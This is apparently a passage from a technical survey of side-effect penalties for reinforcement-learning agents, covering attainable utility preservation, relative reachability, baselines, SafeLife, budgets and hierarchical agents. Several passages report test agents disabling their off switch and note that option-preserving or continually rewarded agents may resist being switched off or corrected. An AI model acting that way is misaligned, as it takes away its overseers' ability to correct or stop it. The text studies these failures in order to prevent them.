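AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose that an agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Its attainable utility after shutdown is 0, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility above the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. As expected, Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. They also noted that penalizing gains hinders useful changes as well as harmful ones.

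Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several altered versions on five gridworlds. Two of the gridworlds check for side effects (wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person who paces back and forth), one checks whether the agent disables its off switch, and the other two check for offsetting and interference. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it showed the fault being tested. AUP with 30 random auxiliary functions, looking nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed all five tests. The starting-state version failed the interference and off-switch tests, the inaction version failed the offsetting test, and the version that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability, run with an inaction baseline and no penalty for gains, failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to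 pass all five with their baseline and a penalty for gains. The table above, where it has no failures with stepwise inaction, supports this. On these small grids, the baseline and the treatment of gains seem to matter more than whether the measure counts states or goals.

The two teams' results differ only on whether agents with a starting-state baseline disable the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone, whereas the AUP agent from Turner's team disabled it unless λ was above 1.

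A model-free version of AUP also failed the off-switch test, for a reason that affects every stepwise penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent remains on, with γ = 0.996, as in the tests. Its value is 1/(1 − γ) = 250 if the agent disables the switch and 0 if the agent is shut down. But after a single no-op, the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, so the value is still 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch is only 250 − 249 = 1.

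The remedy is to look further ahead. An inaction rollout follows the no-op from both the present state and the baseline and compares what happens along the way. For each state, Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V with

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(Iᵏ(s)),

which averages the value over all later steps and gives less weight to distant ones. Turner's team compares the two futures at a single later step, which is simpler but misses whatever happens after it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase breaks in the rollout from the present state and stays whole in the one from the baseline, so the agent pays when it lets go.

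Two years after their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues described a problem that rollouts don't solve. An agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, an open door and a broken vase are the default, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. In the full inaction baseline, the vase stays intact, so an agent using that baseline has a reason to close the door.

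*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous case. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then rolls on by default towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on the baseline includes the collision, so the agent would probably be penalized for braking.

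Closing the door and braking are both examples of offsetting, which means undoing an effect. Offsetting is good when the effect was only a means to the task and bad when the effect was the task's purpose. Stepwise inaction rules out both kinds, so in 2020 Krakovna's team recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode, although its earlier tests had counted against that choice. Designers have not settled on this baseline. The 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses stepwise inaction and penalizes only negative effects.

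### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The method that came with this recommendation turns the penalty into a bonus. While it works on the present task, the agent earns an auxiliary reward for how well it could carry out an unknown future task from where it stands:

r_aux(s) = λ D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and each task consists of reaching one goal state. Vᵢ(s) is E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps to that goal. D(s) is 1 in the last state of the present task and 1 − γ before that, so with γ close to 1 almost all of the bonus comes at the end. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely as a goal. The parcel robot can then still reach every goal after the detour, and it earns a bonus of about λ. After the short route it can reach only half of the goals and earns about λ/2. This λ/2 difference equals the one-off penalty under relative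 reachability.

In this form, the method gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Consider a world with two states, sushi on the belt and sushi eaten. If the agent does nothing, a customer eats the sushi, which can't be undone. If the agent stops the customer, future tasks with and without sushi both remain possible. The agent has a reason to interfere whenever the probability of a task with sushi is more than 1 − γ times the probability of a task without it. With γ = 0.99, the agent lacks this incentive only if future tasks without sushi are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks with it.

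To remove this incentive, the method uses a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that has followed it from the start. Both agents set out for the goal of the future task, and the reward comes only when both have arrived:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the agent and the reference agent need. In the restaurant, the reference agent let the customer eat. It can never reach a goal that requires the sushi, so saving the dish earns nothing.

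The team said that a method creates an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is 0 and only the auxiliary reward remains. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent and earns γ^N′ for each task. Any other policy earns γ^max(N, N′), which cannot be larger because γ is below 1.

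The proof does not extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a visitor comes into the office on one day in ten and knocks over the vase. The robot should leave the visitor alone on that day and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. To do this, it must compare what happens with what would have happened on the same day under the reference agent. A simulator can replay the same chance events for the reference agent, but this can't be done in a real office.

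The tests also included two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can wedge boxes against walls to reach the coins faster. Since a collected coin disappears, every solution is irreversible. The table gives the average number of sushi removals or side effects per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
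| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start protects a vase it can walk around, but this stops working as soon as the task requires an irreversible step. The exact future-task method avoids every fault but has to store values for all pairs of states and goals. The neural network made the largest puzzle feasible and prevented roughly two thirds of the damage there, but the agent still wedged about one box per episode.

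Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli supply a common justification for AUP and future tasks. They imagine a designer who knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent at some later time, with probability p at each step. Until then, the best the agent can do is to maximise

(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)],

where R is drawn from the reward functions the designer might have in mind and V_R(s) is the attainable utility of s under R. The second term rewards keeping options open, and it matters more when the correction is likely to come soon. In this sum a gain in attainable utility counts in the agent's favour, which AUP does not allow. They acknowledge the risk: an agent that keeps its own options open may do so by preventing people from correcting it.

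### Objections to the baselines

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call these penalties impact regularizers. They first point out that doing nothing (the no-op) is a poor standard of safety for an agent steering a car on a highway. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares an action with a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. It subtracts from the action's outcome the rate at which the action does harm relative to that reference. The difficulty is then finding a safe reference for every task.

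Lindner and colleagues next object to the Krakovna team's proposal to allow all offsetting and rely on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. For example, if the agent gets a point for every step on which the vase is off the belt, it will not put the vase back. They see three problems with this approach. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that follow the task's completion. Second, many tasks give reward gradually and have no state that marks them as done. Third, an agent that keeps getting reward after the work is finished has a new reason to resist being switched off.

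As a compromise for rare rewards, Vika had already suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns one. After the rescue, the baseline has the vase off the belt, so the agent has no incentive to put it back. Restarting at the end of each subtask, which seems natural in a hierarchical agent, would bring back the problem of the door. If "leave the house" is a subtask, the new baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

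In their review of these methods, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) favour an intermediate solution in which the agent plans a limited number of steps at a time and compares the whole plan with inaction over the same period. This would allow a robot to close the door behind it without leading it to reverse changes it made long ago, which people may now rely on.

A deeper problem is that small causes can have large effects. If a robot's every movement eventually changes the weather, every movement takes the world far from any no-op baseline. With a high λ the robot stands still, and with a low λ the penalty no longer prevents real damage. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single courses of events. If rain next month is about as likely whether the robot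 moves or not, the movement incurs no penalty. When they wrote, they knew of no method that did this.

They also question rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its current action. A robot that jumps cannot land properly in such a rollout, so the measure penalizes it for a fall it would have avoided. They recommend rolling out the agent's actual policy instead.

### Can a measure do without human values?

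A general penalty is appealing because designers don't have to specify which side effects matter. Lindner and colleagues test this with a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it produces relative to an idle plant. Suppose that, for the same output, one reaction gives off 100 kilograms of oxygen and another gives off 10 kilograms of poison. The controller chooses the second reaction because it produces less waste. Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't fix this, since a high value shuts the plant down and a low value still favors the poisonous reaction. The penalty would also discourage unexpected benefits, such as a way to remove carbon dioxide at no cost.

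Naiff and Goel retell a more extreme example from earlier work on low-impact AI. A system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial compared with that shift if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They conclude that a measure of impact has to account in some way for which changes people care about.

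Defenders of option-based measures answer that mass is the wrong thing to measure. In the comments on Vika's post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong contrasted a pedestrian who dies with a pigeon that flies off the road, and argued that a penalty needs to represent what these events mean. Vika replied that hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon, so relative reachability and attainable utility already distinguish the two. When another researcher, Koen Holtman, pressed her on how such a measure would rank a human against a number of cats or pigeons, she agreed that designers probably can't entirely avoid relying on knowledge of what events mean. She thought an agent might learn this by observing how people have arranged the world, and use it to weight the states or reward functions in the measure.

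Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give some grounds for this hope. They draw the line between benefit and harm at the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and they argue that this course of events reveals a good deal about human preferences. People have improved their surroundings and continue to do so, and their preferences, such as the one for oxygen, evolved to suit the planet they live on. On this view, a baseline reflects human values in places that people have shaped.

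Alex Turner, AUP's lead author, took a different view in the same discussion. He distinguished between keeping a very capable agent from gaining power and preventing ordinary damage such as broken vases. He expected that the first can be done without any account of human values, but that the second will eventually need one, because some effects differ only in what people think of them and others are too far away to change what the agent itself can do. For example, a penalty with γ = 0.996 gives a vase 1,000 steps away less than 2% of the weight of one within reach.

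Despite these replies, the objection still holds for the kind of damage that matters in an office or a factory. Counting options separates large changes from small ones, but poison released downwind may not reduce the controller's options at all. Lindner and colleagues grant that attainable utility can take human values into account through the choice of auxiliary rewards, but they observe that someone then has to write those rewards correctly, which is the difficulty the penalty was meant to remove. Earlier tasks are one source of these rewards. Turner and colleagues suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using what it learned about these tasks to measure side effects in a more ambitious one. A hierarchical agent already learns values for each of its subtasks, so it could use them in the same way with little extra work, but they would protect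 only what those subtasks depend on.

### Which measure suits which environment

The tests behind these recommendations all took place in small gridworlds, and the last two rows rest on argument alone.

| Environment | Baseline | Deviation measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes unless the agent acts, and there are few states | Any of the three | Relative reachability |
| People or machines also change things | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Relative reachability or attainable utility |
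| The task creates a hazard that the agent should remove, such as an open door | Inaction from the start, with a task reward that continues while the task stays done | Relative reachability or future tasks |
| People may need to switch the agent off | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Attainable utility, charging for gains as well as losses |
| There are too many states to list | As the rows above require | Attainable utility with a few auxiliary rewards, or future tasks learned by a neural network |
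| Doing nothing is dangerous | A reference policy that an expert has checked | As the rows above require |
| Some changes are harmless and others of the same size are not | As the rows above require | Attainable utility, with auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value |

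## Setting the weight of the penalty

With the single auxiliary reward function used earlier for the parcel office, the short route has a value of 16 − 10λ and the detour has a value of 14, so the robot takes the detour only when λ exceeds 0.2. For any two plans, this threshold is the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their penalties before multiplying by λ.

In this office, the designer can set λ as high as they like because the detour has no measured side effects, but most careful plans have some. Suppose the upper row has a carpet that the robot's wheels mark, so the detour is penalized too. If λ is too high, both routes are worth less than 0, the value of staying put, and the robot doesn't deliver the parcel.

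| Charge for the detour | Values of λ at which the robot takes the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.22 to 14 |
| 8 | 1 to 1.75 |
| 9 | none |

In the last row, the robot breaks the vase whenever λ is below 1.6 and stays put whenever it is above.

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can fail if the steps are too large. With a charge of 8, if a designer starts at λ = 5 and lowers it in steps of 1.5, the robot stays put at λ = 2 and breaks the vase at λ = 0.5. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier warning that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. Naiff and Goel consider the problem open even for an agent with a correct measure of impact.

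### SafeLife and its side-effect score

The gridworlds described so far have few states and few things to damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, and every other cell stays the same. Some patterns never change, while others repeat or grow chaotically.

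SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or remove live cells next to it. In creation tasks it earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a marked area, and in removal tasks it earns 1 point for each red cell it clears. Green patterns correspond to the vase, since they are often fragile and the reward doesn't depend on them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

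The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. Because the board can be chaotic, the score averages each case over 1,000 further steps. It then takes the earth-mover distance between the two averages, the least total work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and removing it adds 1. If there are no spawners, a board that the agent leaves alone scores 0. Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells and nothing more general.

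They also trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, and refunded λ when the agent restored the cell. This helped somewhat on creation levels without spawners. With λ = 1, green damage fell from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, but the agent's task score also fell, from 48% to 42% of the maximum. On removal levels with spawners, the same penalty made the agent destructive.

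| λ | Task score | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Each new yellow cell differs from the starting state, so an agent can reduce its penalty by destroying the cell. At λ = 0.5, the agent destroyed almost all of them. (Random variation alone gives the yellow patterns a score of about 0.1.) At λ = 1.5, the yellow patterns survive only because the agent does almost nothing. Destroying the cells is the same kind of interference as taking the sushi off the belt. Adjusting λ doesn't fix it, because the baseline causes it.

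The same penalty also needed different weights on different tasks. On creation levels without spawners, λ = 0.5 had almost no effect. In a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, λ = 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

### Attainable utility with a learned reward

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is harder to apply here than in the small gridworlds. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for reward functions that give each state a random number. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single learned auxiliary reward instead. They divided 5 million training steps into three stages:

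1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random and collects images of the board. A neural network called a variational autoencoder then learns to compress each image into a single number from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. This number is the auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, a second network learns the Q-values for this reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns its task with the AUP penalty while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

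The penalty weight λ starts low because an agent that faces a large penalty before it has learned the task will choose the no-op to avoid the penalty. With a low λ, it can learn the task first and then look for a less damaging way to earn the same reward. The usual practice is to start high. Starting low suits a simulator, where early damage does no real harm, but a designer who tunes λ on a real office floor has more reason to start high.

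The table compares these agents with one trained by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | higher | 27.8% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

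The penalty could raise the task reward because these agents were still learning and did not yet have the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have sped up learning by steering the agent towards useful behaviour.

A version of the starting-state penalty, tested on the same tasks, spared more green cells than AUP in the second and third tasks, where the board does not change by itself and the count of changed cells nearly matches the hidden score. But it earned less reward than AUP, and usually none in the task with spawners. AUP therefore has the clearest advantage in that task, where the surroundings change on their own.

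The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. In a second experiment on the first task, AUP with its default settings kept 98% of the reward but caused just over half of the side effects, compared with 27.8% before. In the main comparison, the agents were also tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels.

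The second experiment also tested final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. A motionless agent damages nothing, so a designer who looked only at side effects would choose the highest λ. Surprisingly, the agent did well with one auxiliary reward but poorly with four or eight, although using more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this.

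### Setting a budget instead

To choose λ, a designer has to decide how much task reward an intact vase is worth. It may be easier to decide how many broken vases are acceptable. *Position* (2025) makes this case for constraints in deep learning generally. It argues that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, and that designers can specify the outcome they want by setting a limit in that outcome's units.

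A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a cost budget d to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. For the parcel robot, breaking the vase could have a cost of 1 and the budget could be 0.1 per trip, which allows an average of one broken vase in ten trips.

The usual way to train such an agent is to let λ adjust itself. The agent learns to maximise its return minus λ times its cost, and after each batch of episodes λ changes by

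λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the average cost in that batch and η is a step size. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while the agent is below it. Since a broken vase now costs 1 instead of 10, the robot changes routes at λ = 2, and the multiplier moves towards this value without the designer having to know it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as often the most practical way to train an agent under a constraint.

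In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed weight with a multiplier on eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty and a budget of 25 per episode. They trained new agents for each level, so the results show whether a weight carries over between levels, but not whether a policy does. With a fixed weight of 1, agents stayed within the budget on seven of the eight tasks at the first level, three at the second and two at the third. With a multiplier, they stayed within it on seven, eight and eight tasks, respectively. The table shows one task, in which a robot visits a series of targets while avoiding hazards.

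| Level | Fixed weight: reward | Fixed weight: cost | Multiplier: reward | Multiplier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 10.2 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 50.2 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |

The same fixed weight is stricter than necessary on the first level and far too weak on the third. The multiplier keeps the cost within the budget, but it loses a lot of reward on the harder levels. Much of this loss was avoidable, since another method in the comparison, P3O, earned a reward of 56.0 on the third level at a cost of 23.5. P3O also raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, but by a different rule.

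Other experiments suggest that a good weight in one environment may be a poor one in another. For each of its simulated environments, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose the fixed weight that gave the fewest violations without clearly reducing the reward. That weight was 0.3 for a simple navigation task and 10 for a four-legged robot.

The designer must set a multiplier's step size, but the choice seems to matter less. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the step size from 3 to 30 on three tasks, the cost stayed within about half a point of the budget on two of them. On the third, the largest step size gave a cost of 28.3.

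Budgets also have weaknesses. A budget limits only the average damage, so with a budget of 0.1, the best policy for the parcel robot is to break the vase on one trip in ten, for an average reward of 14.2. The agent also gets no extra reward for causing less damage than the budget allows. On the first level in the table above, the agent with a multiplier used 24.9 of its 25 points, while the one with a fixed weight used 10.2.

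The multiplier can also react too late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the multiplier becomes active only after the average cost has exceeded the budget, and that it can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates are delayed. Training can oscillate because the policy and the multiplier respond to each other, a problem that *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as intrinsic to these methods. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on a walking task with a speed limit. All four met the budget by the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier.

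*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids the multiplier by adding the remaining budget to the state. The agent estimates the lowest possible future cost for each action and rules out any action whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. With a budget of 0, the parcel robot can move one square to the right, because it can still move up from there, but it can't step onto the vase. This works directly when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the exact remaining budget is no longer enough, and the method tracks a different quantity.

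A budget is therefore easier to set than a weight when the cost counts something familiar, such as collisions or broken vases, and someone can say how many are acceptable. It is no easier to set for an abstract measure, because nobody can say how much attainable utility a SafeLife agent should be allowed to destroy when the auxiliary reward is a number that a neural network derived from images. A budget on familiar costs also requires a list of possible damage, which general measures were meant to make unnecessary. Turner and colleagues observe that a complete list of constraints is as hard to write as a complete reward.

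### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

It is possible to combine the two approaches by using an abstract penalty to guide the agent's choices and a count of actual accidents to set λ. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, provide a rule for this:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − target).

The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent observes after each decision, and the target is the average loss that the designer will accept. In the source paper, the rule has the opposite sign because a larger λ generally means bolder behaviour. The rule closely resembles the update rule for a Lagrange multiplier, but it operates while the agent is in use. The agent is not retrained, so it must be able to plan each decision with the latest λ.

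Suppose the parcel robot makes one trip a day and someone replaces the vase whenever it breaks. The penalty for breaking it is 10λ again. The loss is 1 on a day when the vase breaks and 0 otherwise, and the target and η are both 0.1. Each breakage raises λ by 0.09, and each trip without a breakage lowers it by 0.01.

| Trip | λ before the trip | Route | λ after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.09 |
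| 2 | 0.09 | short | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | short | 0.27 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.27, falling to 0.21 | detour | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.20 | short | 0.29 |
| 12 to 20 | 0.29, falling to 0.21 | detour | 0.20 |

From then on, the robot breaks one vase in every ten trips. After 100 trips it has broken 12, and its average breakage rate keeps falling toward the 10% target.

The guarantee requires the agent to be "eventually safe". This means that there must be a weight λ_safe and a number of decisions K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions is no higher than the target. If this holds and λ does not start more than η above λ_safe, then for any t of at least K, the average loss after t decisions is at most

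target + [(λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K] / t.

Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals the target plus (λ(t+1) − λ(1))/(ηt), so it can stay above the target only if λ keeps rising. Eventual safety prevents this by keeping λ from rising more than Kη above λ_safe. In the example, λ_safe is 0.21 and K is 1, which gives a limit of 13.1% after 100 trips, compared with the actual 12%. The proof assumes nothing about how the environment behaves, so it still holds if the environment changes, provided the agent remains eventually safe.

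That condition fails where doing nothing is dangerous, as with the car on a highway, because raising λ does not make the agent safe there. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that showing a safe setting exists requires knowledge of the domain.

One test of the update rule used a simulated robot crossing a busy area, with recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With λ = 0, the robot crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone, and with a fixed, cautious λ it never arrived. With the update rule and η between 100 and 1,000, it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With η = 50, it collided even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. Meeting the average target therefore doesn't rule out a serious accident, and the designer still has to choose η with care.

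*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same rule to the weight of an AUP-style penalty that can use almost any kind of score in place of attainable utilities.

The rule raises λ only after damage occurs, so the starting value of λ matters when the damage is permanent. If λ starts at 1 instead of 0, the parcel robot makes 80 careful trips before it breaks its first vase. If the target is also 0, λ never falls and the robot never breaks a vase. But in the carpeted office, where the detour has a charge of 8, a robot that starts at λ = 2 with a target of 0 never moves.

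## Deciding which level of the hierarchy pays the penalty

In a hierarchy, the designer must choose the penalty's weight and also decide whether to subtract the penalty from the manager's reward, the worker's pseudo-reward, or both.

Suppose the penalty applies only to the manager's reward, and the robot's only carrying skill takes the short route. The manager can order the delivery, worth 16 − 10λ, or leave the robot where it is, worth 0. It orders the delivery when λ is below 1.6, and the worker breaks the vase. When λ is above 1.6, the robot stays where it is. The robot never takes the detour, although the detour is worth 14, because no worker has learned it. Raising the manager's penalty doesn't train a worker to take the detour, because the worker's pseudo-reward stays the same.

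If the penalty applies only to the worker, Dietterich's usual pseudo-reward (0 for arriving, −100 for dropping the parcel) gives the short route a score of −4 − 10λ and the detour −6, so the worker learns the detour once λ exceeds 0.2. The problem is with deliveries that can't be made without damage. For example, another desk might stand at the far end of a corridor one square wide, also four moves away, with a vase in the middle. The manager is not penalized for the vase and values the delivery at 16, so it orders the delivery. If the worker cannot wait, it must either go through the vase, for −4 − 10λ, or drop the parcel at once, for −1 − 100 = −101. It goes through the vase unless λ exceeds 9.7.

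| Who pays | Office with a free upper row | Corridor with no way round |
|---|---|---|
| Manager only, one carrying skill | breaks the vase below 1.6, stays put above | breaks the vase below 1.6, stays put above |
| Worker only | breaks the vase below 0.2, takes the detour above | breaks the vase below 9.7, stays put above |
| Both | breaks the vase below 0.2, takes the detour above | breaks the vase below 1.6, stays put above |

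A side-effect penalty can lead a worker to change how it does a job, or a manager to decline the job. When the penalty applies to both levels with the same weight, any weight above 1.6 makes the robot spare both vases and still deliver the office parcel. The two weights can differ, but some combinations prevent delivery. With 0.1 for the worker and 2 for the manager, the worker learns the short route, the manager doesn't select it, and the robot stands idle in the office even though a usable detour exists.

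### When only the manager pays

Penalising only the manager is still attractive because the designer can keep a library of finished skills and retrain only the policy that picks among them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing this in a simulated city. The agent has four fixed options, each of which drives it to the next intersection in one direction. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal. In half the episodes, children are out of school and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. On the larger of two maps, a military zone is always off limits. An episode ends at the first violation.

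On the larger map, penalized managers either failed to reach the goal reliably or learned to do so only after hundreds of violations. With a fixed penalty per violation, the manager never learned to reach the goal at any of six weights from 0.1 to 1, and it still committed about 140 violations during training. With a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 0, the result depended on the multiplier's step size. At the smallest step size, the agent learned to reach the goal reliably but committed 817 violations during training. At the largest, it committed 206 and never reached the goal.

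Unlike the parcel robot, which had only one carrying skill, these managers could combine their options into a safe route. Since an episode ends at the first violation, the agent with the slowest multiplier must have learned such a route, though only after many violations during training. The manager with a fixed penalty never learned a safe route.

Ascari and colleagues' own method changes how the manager picks options and leaves the reward unchanged. It estimates the probability that each option will run from start to finish without a violation, multiplies the manager's probability of picking that option by this estimate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The manager therefore never picks an option that is sure to cause a violation, however high the expected reward. When the agent learned the estimates beforehand, it solved the larger map with almost no violations. When it learned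 them during training on the task, it had 83% fewer violations than with the multiplier. The estimates rely on hand-written rules about pedestrians and the military zone, so the method enforces a list of hazards and does not address damage outside that list.

A manager can also avoid hazards when its workers ignore them, provided that it can string together enough short subgoals. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) trained a worker to take the shortest path between nearby points, regardless of hazards. The worker also learned to predict the penalty for each short trip. A search at the upper level adds up these predictions and looks for the shortest chain of waypoints whose total penalty stays within a set limit. In the parcel office, such a search could set its first waypoint directly above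 the starting square and continue along the upper row, so the robot would take the detour even though no worker had learned it.

In a maze with two hazardous areas, where each step inside them counted 1 against the budget, this agent reached the goal almost every time. It exceeded a budget of 4 on 4% of trips, and budgets of 7 and 10 on 6% each. Two methods without a hierarchy, both built to respect budgets, almost never reached the goal. Because only the search uses the budget, Lu and colleagues could change it without retraining the worker.

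They also ran a version with random costs, in which the search limits the average cost of the worst trips instead of the average over all trips. With a limit of 10 on the worst tenth, those trips averaged 12.1, slightly over the limit. Of all trips, 7% exceeded 10, compared with 30.5% for a similar planner that ignores costs. The method assumes, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, that the worker reliably reaches its waypoints and predicts its own costs well.

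Lu and colleagues give the whole budget to the upper level because it is hard for two learning levels to share one. Suppose the parcel robot may break one vase in a morning and has to serve both the office and the corridor. It should break a vase in the corridor, where there is no other way, and take the detour in the office, for 16 + 14 = 30 points. If it breaks one in the office instead, it gets 16 and has to leave the second parcel where it is. The right behaviour in the office therefore depends on the corridor. The manager has to hand out shares that never add up to more than the total, and the worker has to act well under any share it might receive. Lu and colleagues found no existing method that could do both. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) describes the same difficulty in planning, where subtasks that an agent could otherwise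 learn separately become coupled once they draw on one budget.

### What "doing nothing" means for a whole option

A further problem is that a general side-effect penalty is ambiguous at the manager's level. The stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action, but the manager's latest action is an option that may last k steps. The designer can penalize each of the k steps relative to a single no-op and pass the sum to the manager, or compare the state at the end of the option with the state after k no-ops in a row.

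For the vase, both readings give a penalty of 10λ, but they differ when an option changes something and then changes it back. Suppose a robot can reach the next room in 6 steps by opening a fire door and shutting it behind itself, or in 10 steps by another route. An auxiliary reward has an attainable utility of 10 while the door is shut and 7 while it is open. Stepwise AUP gives a penalty of 3λ for opening the door and another 3λ for shutting it, since it penalises gains as well as losses. The whole-option comparison gives no penalty, because the door is shut at the start and end. With λ = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, the door route totals −12 under the stepwise penalty and −6 under the whole-option penalty, while the longer route totals −10. If the worker is penalised per step and the manager per option, the worker will avoid the door even though the manager's objective favours using it.

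The stepwise penalty can also be lower than the whole-option penalty. Suppose the robot brushes against a vase, which wobbles for one step and then falls unless the robot steadies it. Right after the brush, the robot can still save the vase, so attainable utility has not dropped and the stepwise charge is 0. On the next step, the robot walks on and the vase falls, but it would also have fallen during a no-op, so the charge is 0 again. The whole-option penalty compares the broken vase with an intact one and charges the full 10λ. With rollouts, the stepwise version would also penalize the break, but it would require more prediction.

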